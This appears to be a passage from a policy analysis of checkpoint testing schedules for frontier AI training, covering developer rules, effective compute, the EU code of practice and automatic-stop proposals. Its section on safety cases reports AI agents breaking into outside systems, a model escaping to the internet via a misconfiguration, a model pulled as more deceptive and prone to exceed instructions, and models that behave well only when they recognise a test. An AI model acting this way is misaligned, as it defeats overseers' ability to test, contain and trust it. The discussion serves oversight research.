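tests, where the brackets mean rounding down. The table applies this to a hundredfold rise. It also shows when the tests would fall in a single 100-day run that uses ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, at a constant rate. The last column assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year, an illustrative figure from Anthropic's policy that combines three times more computing with algorithms three times as efficient.

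| Rule | Tests in a hundredfold rise | Tests in the 100-day run | Time between tests at ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 6 | Days 20, 40 and 80 | 3.8 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 3 | Day 40 | 7.6 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 2 | Day 60 | 9.8 months |

The rules require fewer tests when the increase in effective compute between models is smaller. If the new run used only three times the effective compute of the last tested model, the twofold rule would require one checkpoint test, two thirds of the way through, and the other two rules would require none.

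The last column also shows that Anthropic's time limit would usually require a test before its fourfold compute trigger did. At ninefold growth a year, compute rises about 1.7 times in three months and three times in six. Doubling the time limit from three months to six in 2024 therefore loosened the rule considerably, even though the fourfold trigger stayed the same.

### What can change between two tests

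*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the best-known example of a rapid change. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold rise in compute. The assessment concludes that a model's risks could conceivably change over a threefold rise or less, so OpenAI's interval is wiser than Anthropic's.

During a fivefold rise, the twofold rule guarantees at least two tests and the fourfold rule at least one. Under the sixfold rule, the whole change could happen between tests. The example is good evidence that abilities can appear quickly. But because it covers only one general skill, which is not dangerous, it provides little evidence of how often this happens or whether dangerous abilities behave the same way.

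How much an unseen change matters depends on the buffer. Suppose a model with effective compute C passes a test with a sixfold buffer. If the buffer is sound, models trained in the same way are safe up to 6C. The next test is due at 4C under the fourfold rule, and the developer needs the result before training reaches 6C. In the 100-day run above, the test would begin on day 40 and the buffer would run out on day 60, leaving 20 days, just enough for an assessment lasting a couple of weeks. A sixfold interval with a sixfold buffer would leave no time unless training stopped for the test.

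A buffer also has to allow for weak elicitation. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that thresholds need a margin because no company, however skilled, can draw out a model's full abilities as the internet will after release. A developer that schedules tests only by compute would miss a gain like the one Qin and colleagues got from a new scaffold.

Without a credible buffer, the length of the interval is largely a guess, and Anthropic conceded in 2024 that it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. That weakens the case for an interval of exactly fourfold, but it is a reason to test more often, because a developer who can't tell how far ahead a passed test stays valid should not rely on it for long.

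### Why effective compute is hard to measure

Counting the operations in a training run is straightforward. The difficulty is putting a number on better algorithms and data. One method asks how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new model's loss. If the loss under the old recipe follows

L = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is compute, E is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and A and α describe how quickly the loss falls, then a fall from L₁ to L₂ corresponds to a rise in effective compute of

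[(L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E)]^(1/α).

If α is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the exponent is 20, and a 1% error in the ratio inside the brackets changes the answer by about 22%.

The floor E causes more trouble, because nobody knows its value. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce important mathematical results. If α is still 0.05, this drop in loss means a 37-fold rise in effective compute if E is 0 and a 115-fold rise if E is 0.2. The fourfold rule would have required two tests in the first case and three in the second.

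The choice of text also affects the measured loss. Pachocki used OpenAI's internal code, so extra training on code could make a model look more advanced than it would if measured on ordinary prose. A company that used different text, or divided it into tokens differently, would get numbers that are hard to compare with OpenAI's.

Loss also misses much of what happens after pre-training. Pachocki notes that reasoning step by step does not lower the loss, although it makes models far more capable. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Tests scheduled by that loss would hardly ever have come due in the years when reasoning models arrived. A developer could count the compute for reinforcement learning separately, but would have to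 decide how much of it equals a unit of pre-training, and the answer probably differs between mathematics and general knowledge. A time limit avoids this question, which is a good reason to have one even if compute seems more scientific.

### Why developers loosened the rules

According to its changelog, Anthropic's main reason in 2024 was that the three-month interval made teams put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and left them less time to improve their methods. This is plausible, because a two-week assessment every three months takes up about 15% of a team's year for one model. A company with several models and several kinds of danger to test for would need several teams or very long hours.

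Still, Anthropic extended the limit by three months when the evaluations had been three days late, which was much more than the problem required. It could have kept the old interval for automated tests, which take days at most, and used the new one only for full assessments. Lack of time also doesn't fully explain the gaps in elicitation, because asking a model to reason in writing before it answers takes little preparation.

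Anthropic gave different reasons for the 2026 rewrite. It argues that a developer who pauses alone to build safeguards may let less careful rivals take the lead, so it no longer promises to meet its most ambitious standards regardless of what others do. It adds that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The argument about rivals is a serious objection to promising pauses, but it doesn't explain why the company dropped the test interval, because automated tests on a few checkpoints use well under 1% of a large run's compute and need not stop the run. Uncertainty about the right tests is a reason not to fix their content years in advance, but a company can still commit to when it will test.

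OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's later documents concentrate on what happens once a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High", a level below "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models the company has deployed externally. It also applies to some models in internal use, for the risk that they escape oversight. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind rule that corporate safety bodies will review the response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", but the rule does not set how often models are tested for this.

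Outside assessors have tended to favour short intervals, with reservations. *A brief assessment* preferred OpenAI's rule only if the company could stick to it. The summary on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the framework's advance commitments, but its writer withdrew most of the praise after concluding that the danger thresholds were too high. Frequent tests are of little use if a model has to become extremely dangerous before a result changes anything, so judging a policy only by how often it requires tests can make a weak policy look better than it is.

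Such grades also assess what companies promise, not whether they keep those promises. The public knows about the three-day delay because Anthropic reported it. Its current policy provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether the company has followed its main procedures. Those procedures don't include a test interval, so the reviewer has no deadline to check against.

### Quick measures that trigger full tests

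A developer can also schedule tests according to the model's progress. The Frontier Model Forum describes "leading indicators", inexpensive measures that a company tracks throughout development to decide which training run needs a full assessment. They might include the loss, effective compute and scores on short automated tests. When an indicator reaches a set level, the company starts the full assessment. The Forum acknowledges that live dashboards for tracking these indicators are not yet established practice.

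The alarm level has to leave room for error. Suppose that models with a certain dangerous ability score 60 on average on a quick biology test, with a standard deviation of 5. If the scores are normally distributed, an alarm at 60 would miss half of these models, while an alarm at 50 would miss about 2%. If a model's score rises by 5 points a week, the lower alarm also goes off two weeks earlier. However, it triggers full assessments of more models that turn out to be harmless. A developer can estimate these figures only from models that already have the ability, and few such models exist when the ability is new.

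METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* adapts the idea for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. The template starts with low-cost evaluations and a threshold for general capability, and adds the measures for hazardous capabilities later. This spares small companies most of the expense. But a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while its general scores remain low.

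Pachocki proposes that the whole industry use loss as an indicator. He expects further major abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on evaluations before anyone first uses models with losses that low. He also proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that no company would cross until it had better ways of monitoring AI systems. Such a trigger would need no extra tests.

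Developers could use a limit on loss to decide when to test, but not what to test for. Pachocki writes that he does not know what the next abilities will be and that "we may not be testing for them today". The figures also come from OpenAI's own models, and Patel and colleagues found that loss is a poor guide to ability when models have trained on different data. A falling learning rate could also take a run below the limit within days, after weeks safely above it. A sensible limit would therefore apply to the loss that a checkpoint could reach after a short decline in the learning rate.

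The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone for better monitoring, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Even so, publishing the losses gives outsiders a record of how quickly a company's base models are improving, which no interval rule has given them.

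### Safety cases before further training

In 2026 OpenAI stopped training several times for safety reasons. In July, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites this incident and preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cyberattack. The company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it held back its largest planned run for longer while using smaller runs and evaluations to study the model and check its safeguards. Also in August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

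Another pause followed in September, after an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with tighter controls and no internet access for frontier training. Incidents, rather than scheduled evaluations, set off both pauses, and early evidence about a model also contributed to the first.

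During the September pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI would apply the idea to training, before a model is deployed. However, it calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

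OpenAI's proposed guidelines would let several senior managers veto a training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Test results would have more force than under an interval rule, because training would need approval to continue. But most of the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and some of them run the research.

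The guidelines recommend a new use for checkpoints from frontier runs, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. After a safety analysis, developers would use them to attack the isolated environments in which models train, so that engineers can close any way out before the run produces a stronger model. The guidelines also recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set levels at which this would block further training. Without this check, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every scheduled evaluation.

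OpenAI combines these tests with continuous monitoring of what models do during training. Software monitors tool use and alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes. According to Help Net Security, this takes extra compute equal to 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Generating text accounts for about a quarter of the compute in reinforcement learning, so monitoring everything the model writes would add about 5% to the compute for that stage. That is far more than a few automated tests add to a large pre-training run. Monitoring can catch a model attempting something forbidden, but it can't reveal an ability that the model hasn't yet used.

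The word "continuing" leaves it unclear how often reviews must happen. If a run lasts two months without a break, one safety case at the start might satisfy the requirement, even though the model is much more capable by the end. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It also calls for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Reviews between stages are easy to schedule and hard to overlook, but unlike the twofold rule, they do not limit how much a model may improve within the research stage.

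OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding a problem late. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Tests on earlier checkpoints might have revealed this behaviour early enough to correct the run. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for new reinforcement-learning runs. thezvi doubts that the safety-case guidelines would be enough but thinks that fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is.

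Anthropic has meanwhile slowed down without an incident to prompt it. The company postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, according to an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also trying a 14-day delay between finishing training of a new leading model and using it to make the next generation more capable. The delay gives researchers time to examine the finished model, but it doesn't help them catch problems at checkpoints during training.

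Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require risk assessments when a company begins to train a new frontier model, when it begins to use one internally, and when it releases one. This would go further than Anthropic's own policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even what Anthropic presents to the industry as best practice "woefully inadequate". At the start of training there is no new model to test, so assessors would have to predict from earlier models how far abilities will rise during the run. Anthropic said in 2024 that it could not make such predictions with confidence using its methods.

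## The European Union's code: tests at trigger points

A company can rewrite or drop a voluntary testing rule, as Anthropic did. In the European Union, the law has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them since August 2025. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply, partly by testing models still in training, but it lets each developer choose when to run those tests.

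### From the AI Act to the code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These models match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the provider to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also assess and reduce the risks of developing and releasing the model. The article sets no dates for these duties.

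The law presumes systemic risk if training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 200 billion weights reaches that threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens. Ai2 used about a tenth of that compute to pre-train its larger Olmo 3 model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count the compute for post-training and for generating private training data, including samples the developer discards. Evaluations don't count, so a provider close to the threshold has no reason to test less.

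In its guidelines, the Commission interprets a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, and says the provider must assess the model's risks continuously from then on, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. This interpretation isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on it. The law is less clear about a model that a company trains purely for its own use. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a powerful model that only the company's own researchers use may fall outside it.

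The code of practice followed in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues present in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* as a guide to showing compliance. Signing is voluntary, but the duty under Article 55 applies either way. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can show compliance more easily, but following the code doesn't conclusively prove it. The code is meant to serve until European standards replace it.

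### What signatories must do during training

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. The framework must name and justify the trigger points at which the company will run "lighter-touch" evaluations. Samwald and colleagues list six ways to define a trigger point: time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute (the compute a model uses to produce its answers) and affordances, such as the tools it can use. For example, a company could test every month, at every doubling of training compute, at the end of pre-training, before giving its own staff access or before connecting the model to a browser.

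The list consists of examples, and the code sets no minimum number of trigger points. The trigger points have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. That rules out an arbitrary choice, but people could still disagree a lot about which trigger points qualify.

"Lighter-touch" has no definition of its own either. It means that the evaluation does not have to meet the standards that the code sets for a full assessment:

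| | Lighter-touch evaluation | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | At the company's trigger points | Before release, and again if the case for release weakens or a periodic update is due |
| Method | Automated tests, for example | State-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones, and an estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm |
| Elicitation | No set standard | At least as good as that of the likely attackers |
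| Staff | No set qualifications | Experts in testing and in the danger concerned |
| Time for testing | No set minimum | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Independent external evaluators | Optional | Compulsory, with two exceptions |

A likelihood test on a base model or a probe like that of Liu and colleagues could count as a lighter-touch evaluation. Tests that take little compute are practical to run often, but the code does not require a company to check that such a test would detect a new ability before a full evaluation did. A company could therefore run a weak test at every trigger point and learn little about the danger.

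The code's main protection against this is a safety margin, the size of which is up to each company. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to allow for weak elicitation and for further gains in capability after the test. It also has to divide each of the main risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The four main risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

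### Staff, time and outside evaluators

The code is much more detailed about the resources needed for a full assessment. Suitable evaluators might have a relevant doctorate, three years' experience in the field, or have developed a widely used evaluation method. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough compute for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find faults that artificially lower a score, such as the formatting problem that reduced Ai2's mathematics score to zero.

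The 20 business days are longer than the Frontier Model Forum's estimate for a bottleneck assessment, which is a few days to a couple of weeks. They also cover designing and debugging the tests, and companies could do some of that work before the model is ready. A company need not repeat any part of a previous assessment that still fits the model, so a well-documented checkpoint test could shorten the assessment before release if it met the stricter standards.

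Independent external evaluators must take part unless one of two exceptions applies. The first is for a model that is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or safer. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of nothing else that makes it more dangerous. The second applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

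Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, still have to run the tests, but they can write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, for help with outside evaluation. This relief probably matters less than it seems, because few small companies are likely to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

### One run from notification to release

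Suppose a company signs the code and plans to pre-train a model for 100 days at a constant rate, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and then post-train it for 30 days. It has never trained a model this large. It estimates the compute just before the run begins, as the European Commission expects. The law, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 52*, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The company takes all the time the rules allow and chooses three trigger points: halfway through pre-training, the end of pre-training and the end of post-training.

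| Day | Stage of the run | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pre-training begins | The compute estimate |
| 14 | | Notification to the Commission |
| 20 | Compute passes 10²⁵ operations | Nothing further |
| 42 | | A confirmed framework, four weeks after notification |
| 49 | | The framework goes to the AI Office |
| 50 | Halfway through pre-training | First lighter-touch evaluation |
| 100 | Pre-training ends | Second lighter-touch evaluation |
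| 130 | Post-training ends | Third lighter-touch evaluation, then the full assessment |
| 158 | Full assessment ends | Decision on whether the risks are acceptable |
| 165 | Release | Model Report to the AI Office |

The company does not need a confirmed list of trigger points for the first 42 days. A run as short as Olmo 3's 56 days could be three quarters complete by then. This mostly affects newcomers, because a company with an existing framework can apply its trigger points from the first day. A newcomer also has to start looking for outside evaluators by about day 100 if it wants them ready for the full assessment.

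Suppose an automated biology test on day 50 gives a worrying score. The company must then test more broadly or deeply, or start a full assessment, but the code does not automatically require it to stop training. If it keeps training during a full assessment of 20 business days, the assessment ends on day 78. By then training has used 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, 56% more than at the checkpoint under test. The safety margin has to cover whatever the model has learned since day 50.

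If the company concludes that the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it may continue development only after taking measures that make them acceptable, and it must repeat the assessment to confirm this. The measures depend on the danger. If the main concern is that someone could steal a model able to help with biological weapons, better protection of the weights might be enough for training to resume. The company could also remove hazardous biology texts from the remaining training data. No outside body has to approve the decision to continue.

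A pause for a second assessment of the same length would last 28 days. For a $50 million run, that would waste about $14 million of computing unless the GPUs were used for other work. The company chooses both the alarm level and the trigger points, so it has a strong financial reason to set the alarm level high or the trigger points late.

The AI Office might not hear about the day-50 result until release, 115 days later. The company must normally submit its Model Report by then. The report has to include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can accept a shorter interim report if it considers that the company is acting in good faith, and wait up to 15 more business days for the full one. It encourages informal contact during training and can ask for information earlier,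 but the code does not require companies to report each checkpoint test as it happens.

### Signatories and their published rules

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not yet affect them.

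The signatories' public policies include little detail about trigger points. OpenAI's safety reviews between stages of development come closest, but an outsider can't learn from them, or from the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon, the date or amount of compute at which the next checkpoint test is due.

Signatories may have set more precise trigger points in documents that the public cannot see. They give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code requires each signatory to review, at least once a year after its first release, whether it has kept to its framework. Outsiders cannot check that review against unpublished trigger points.

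### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models itself, and request measures such as recalling a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than the cost of automated tests at every trigger point. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

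For companies that have signed the code, the European Commission intends to focus on whether they follow it. A trigger point in a company's framework is therefore more than a voluntary promise, because skipping it gives the AI Office a specific failure to investigate. Showing that a company chose too few trigger points would be much harder, because the code sets no number and the AI Office would have to argue that the chosen points were not appropriate.

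### How American state laws differ

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, so it would not cover the company in the example. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They review those assessments when they decide to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company. They also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

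SB 53 does not require developers to test checkpoints or name trigger points. It does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the state could penalise a company that promised to test at every doubling of compute and did not. But the company could delete the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely adopts California's approach and also does not require testing during training. The European code demands more than either law, because a signatory's framework must include some testing during training.

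### Should companies choose their own trigger points?

The obvious objection to the code is that it lets companies decide how often to test their own models. A company that names a single test at the end of pre-training, rather than many trigger points, avoids most of the risk of missing a test or getting a result that delays its product. The AI Office can challenge the company's justification, but it needs people who understand frontier training to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

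The usual defence is that fixed trigger points would soon be out of date. The law's own threshold supports this. In the same statement, the experts wrote that 10²⁵ operations might have been a suitable limit when the Act passed, but that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. A trigger based on pre-training loss would also have missed much of the progress in reasoning models.

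But the threshold became outdated because it is an absolute amount of compute. A rule to test at every doubling of compute adjusts to the size of the models, and a rule to test every three months does not depend on the technology at all. The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave the content of the tests open, but a poor reason to set no minimum frequency. The code could have required, for example, at least one test in each stage of training and one for every fourfold rise in compute, while leaving companies free to add others. Some of those tests would be unnecessary for a model far from any danger, but automated tests cost little compared with a large training run. Companies might also do no more than the minimum, but it would still rule out the weakest frameworks.

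The drafting experts wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would let it add a minimum and correct it later. Companies could also agree on a minimum sooner. In January 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other signatories held the first meeting of a task force led by the AI Office. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes it as a group for coordinating guidance, technical developments and research.

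## Two proposals to make tests during training compulsory

The European code requires its signatories to test models during training but lets them decide when. A one-page blog post, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt 2023), had earlier proposed a stricter rule, under which tests would become more frequent as a run grows and software would stop the run if a score jumped. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024), a detailed plan for a new American agency, proposed that developers should have to predict a model's abilities at set stages of training, with a regulator stepping in if the predictions were wrong.

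### Regular tests and the option of a pause

Both proposals would make compulsory a practice that *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had recommended. The paper, whose 21 authors included several from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, advised developers to test earlier models and small experimental ones before a large run, and to use the results to forecast what the planned model would do. During the run, researchers could test at regular intervals for dangerous abilities and for any tendency to use them harmfully. If the results were worrying enough, the developer should delay a planned run or pause one under way. It could then study why the ability had appeared, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model.

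One reason to test a model before it is finished is that safety training can hide what the base model can do. To limit the cost of pausing training, Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to keep other useful work ready for the GPUs and not to promise customers or investors a release date. Keeping the GPUs busy matters because most of the cost of a pause comes from idle hardware.

They did not say how long the intervals should be or which scores should lead to a pause. They suggested that governments could require outside audits of highly capable general-purpose models, and that a developer might one day need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator to proceed with a risky training run.

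They also identified a danger that compulsory testing would make worse. A developer that changes its training method whenever a checkpoint fails, and carries on as soon as one passes, may end up selecting models that only look safe. A legal requirement to pass before continuing gives the developer more reason to do this. Shevlane and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private, which helps if the developer cannot work out what those tests contain from repeated failures.

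### Why compute is not enough

Hillebrandt observes that compute is easy to measure, while the effect of a better algorithm or data set is hard to foresee. He estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every nine months. At that rate, a developer would need only a sixteenth as much after three years, so a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as good as one that had taken 10²⁶. Unlike a better chip design, a better algorithm also makes every existing chip more useful.

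xAI's Grok 4 provides evidence for this. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect it lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. They still recommend compute as a first filter, because a regulator can estimate it cheaply before training begins, when there is no model to test. This argument is persuasive and doesn't conflict with Hillebrandt's main point, because a regulator can use compute to decide who has to run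 tests and the results to decide what happens next.

### An early check at small scale

To avoid surprises, Hillebrandt would have developers first try a new algorithm or data set with little compute, for example by pausing training at 10¹⁹ operations. If the model is already much better than the previous leading model, further training would bring large jumps in capability, and the developer could stop.

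Taken literally, this check would hardly ever stop anything. The 100-day run in the European example, which uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, passes 10¹⁹ in less than two seconds. A separate small model trained with that much compute might have 300 million weights and about 6 billion tokens of training data. To beat a leading model trained with 10²⁵ operations, it would have to use compute a million times more efficiently. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, that improvement would take 15 years.

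The idea works better as a comparison between small models. Ai2 chose its pre-training data with models that each took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, a twentieth of Hillebrandt's figure, and likelihood tests could distinguish good mixtures from bad ones. A developer could train small models with the old recipe and the new one. If the new recipe needs 10¹⁹ operations to reach a loss for which the old one needed 3 × 10¹⁹, this is evidence of a threefold gain, and the developer can begin its full tests at a third of the compute it had planned. The comparison should use complete small runs rather than early checkpoints of a large run, which score too low while the learning rate is high. But the gain may not be the same at a larger scale, and tests on small models will miss any ability that appears only in large ones.

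### Tests that come faster and faster

After 10²² operations, Hillebrandt wants the intervals between tests to shrink exponentially. The 100-day run reaches that point in half an hour, so nearly all of it would fall under this rule. He gives no formula, but one simple version makes each interval 90% as long as the last. If the first interval is ten days, test n falls on day

t = 100 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ),

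which gives days 10, 19 and 27. The intervals would eventually become absurdly short, so the rule needs a minimum, here one day. The table compares this schedule with a test at every doubling of compute after 10²² operations.

| Part of the run | Tests with shrinking intervals | Tests at every doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 25 | 2 | 10 |
| Days 26 to 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Days 51 to 75 | 7 | 0 |
| Days 76 to 100 | 18 | 1 |

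A good argument for testing each time compute doubles is that the loss tends to fall by a similar amount with each doubling, so a model may improve about as much between days 25 and 50 as between days 50 and 100. If the only aim were to test after equal amounts of expected progress, Hillebrandt's schedule would put far too many tests at the end.

But progress late in a run is more dangerous, because that is when a model may go beyond anything people have already studied. It can also be unusually fast, because the learning rate falls and the developer brings in specialised data. Midtraining the larger Olmo 3 model took less than 2% as many tokens as pre-training, yet greatly improved its mathematics. A schedule based on doublings could miss this stage entirely.

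The extra tests would be practical if automated, since even 30 agentic tests would add only about 0.1% to the compute for a large run. Full assessments that take specialists two weeks could not follow such a schedule. Running so many tests also creates a statistical problem.

### When should a jump stop the run?

Hillebrandt proposes that software automatically stop training if a score jumps or suddenly departs from its trend, or if early tests suggest that the model will end up far ahead of existing ones.

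Imagine that a developer runs 20 tests on each of 50 checkpoints, and sets the alarm to go off whenever a score exceeds its trend by an amount that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. It makes 1,000 comparisons, so it should expect about 50 false alarms even if every ability is developing exactly as before. If the tests are independent, the chance that the very first checkpoint sets off at least one alarm is

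1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The run would get past its second checkpoint without an alarm only 13% of the time.

The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each test then has to pass a threshold of 0.005%, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole run is at most 5%. The cost of this correction is that real jumps go unnoticed. If a test's standard error is one point, as in the earlier comparison of two checkpoints question by question, the results for a real jump of 3 points are:

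| Rule for stopping | Rise needed | False alarms expected per run | Chance of catching the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 1.6 points | 50 | 91% |
| One test at 0.005% | 3.9 points | 0.05 | 19% |
| Two tests in a row at 5% | 1.6 points each time | 2.5 | 83% |
| Three tests in a row at 5% | 1.6 points each time | 0.13 | 76% |

Repeating the test after an alarm is much better than making the first test very strict. The repeat needs new questions, and preferably the next checkpoint, because retesting the same checkpoint does not remove checkpoint noise. A developer who ignores that noise can badly underestimate the number of false alarms. If scores vary by 2 points rather than the assumed 1, an alarm set at 1.6 points goes off by chance 21% of the time, giving about 205 false alarms instead of 50.

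Hillebrandt saw that testing so often would cause false alarms, and proposed randomisation to limit them. In one version, software takes the differences between past scores and their trend, shuffles them among the checkpoints thousands of times, and records the largest apparent jump in each shuffle. It then sets the alarm threshold so that only 5% of these largest jumps exceed it. If the software keeps each checkpoint's 20 scores together in the shuffle, the method accounts for tests whose scores rise and fall together, so the threshold can be less strict than with simple division.

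This is a sound way to set the threshold, but it still requires a trade-off between false alarms and missed jumps. It also needs enough past checkpoints to shuffle, which a new run does not have. It assumes that the errors are interchangeable, although scores vary more at some stages of training than at others.

A statistically real jump may also be harmless. An automatic rule would probably have stopped Olmo 3 during midtraining, when its mathematics scores rose just as Ai2 intended. Leaked test questions or a correction to the software that reads the answers can also cause a jump. Conversely, a dangerous ability can grow steadily without jumping. It would therefore be more sensible for an alarm to start a closer examination automatically and for people to decide whether to stop training, unless the model has also crossed a fixed danger level.

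### Who would do the testing, and on whose machines

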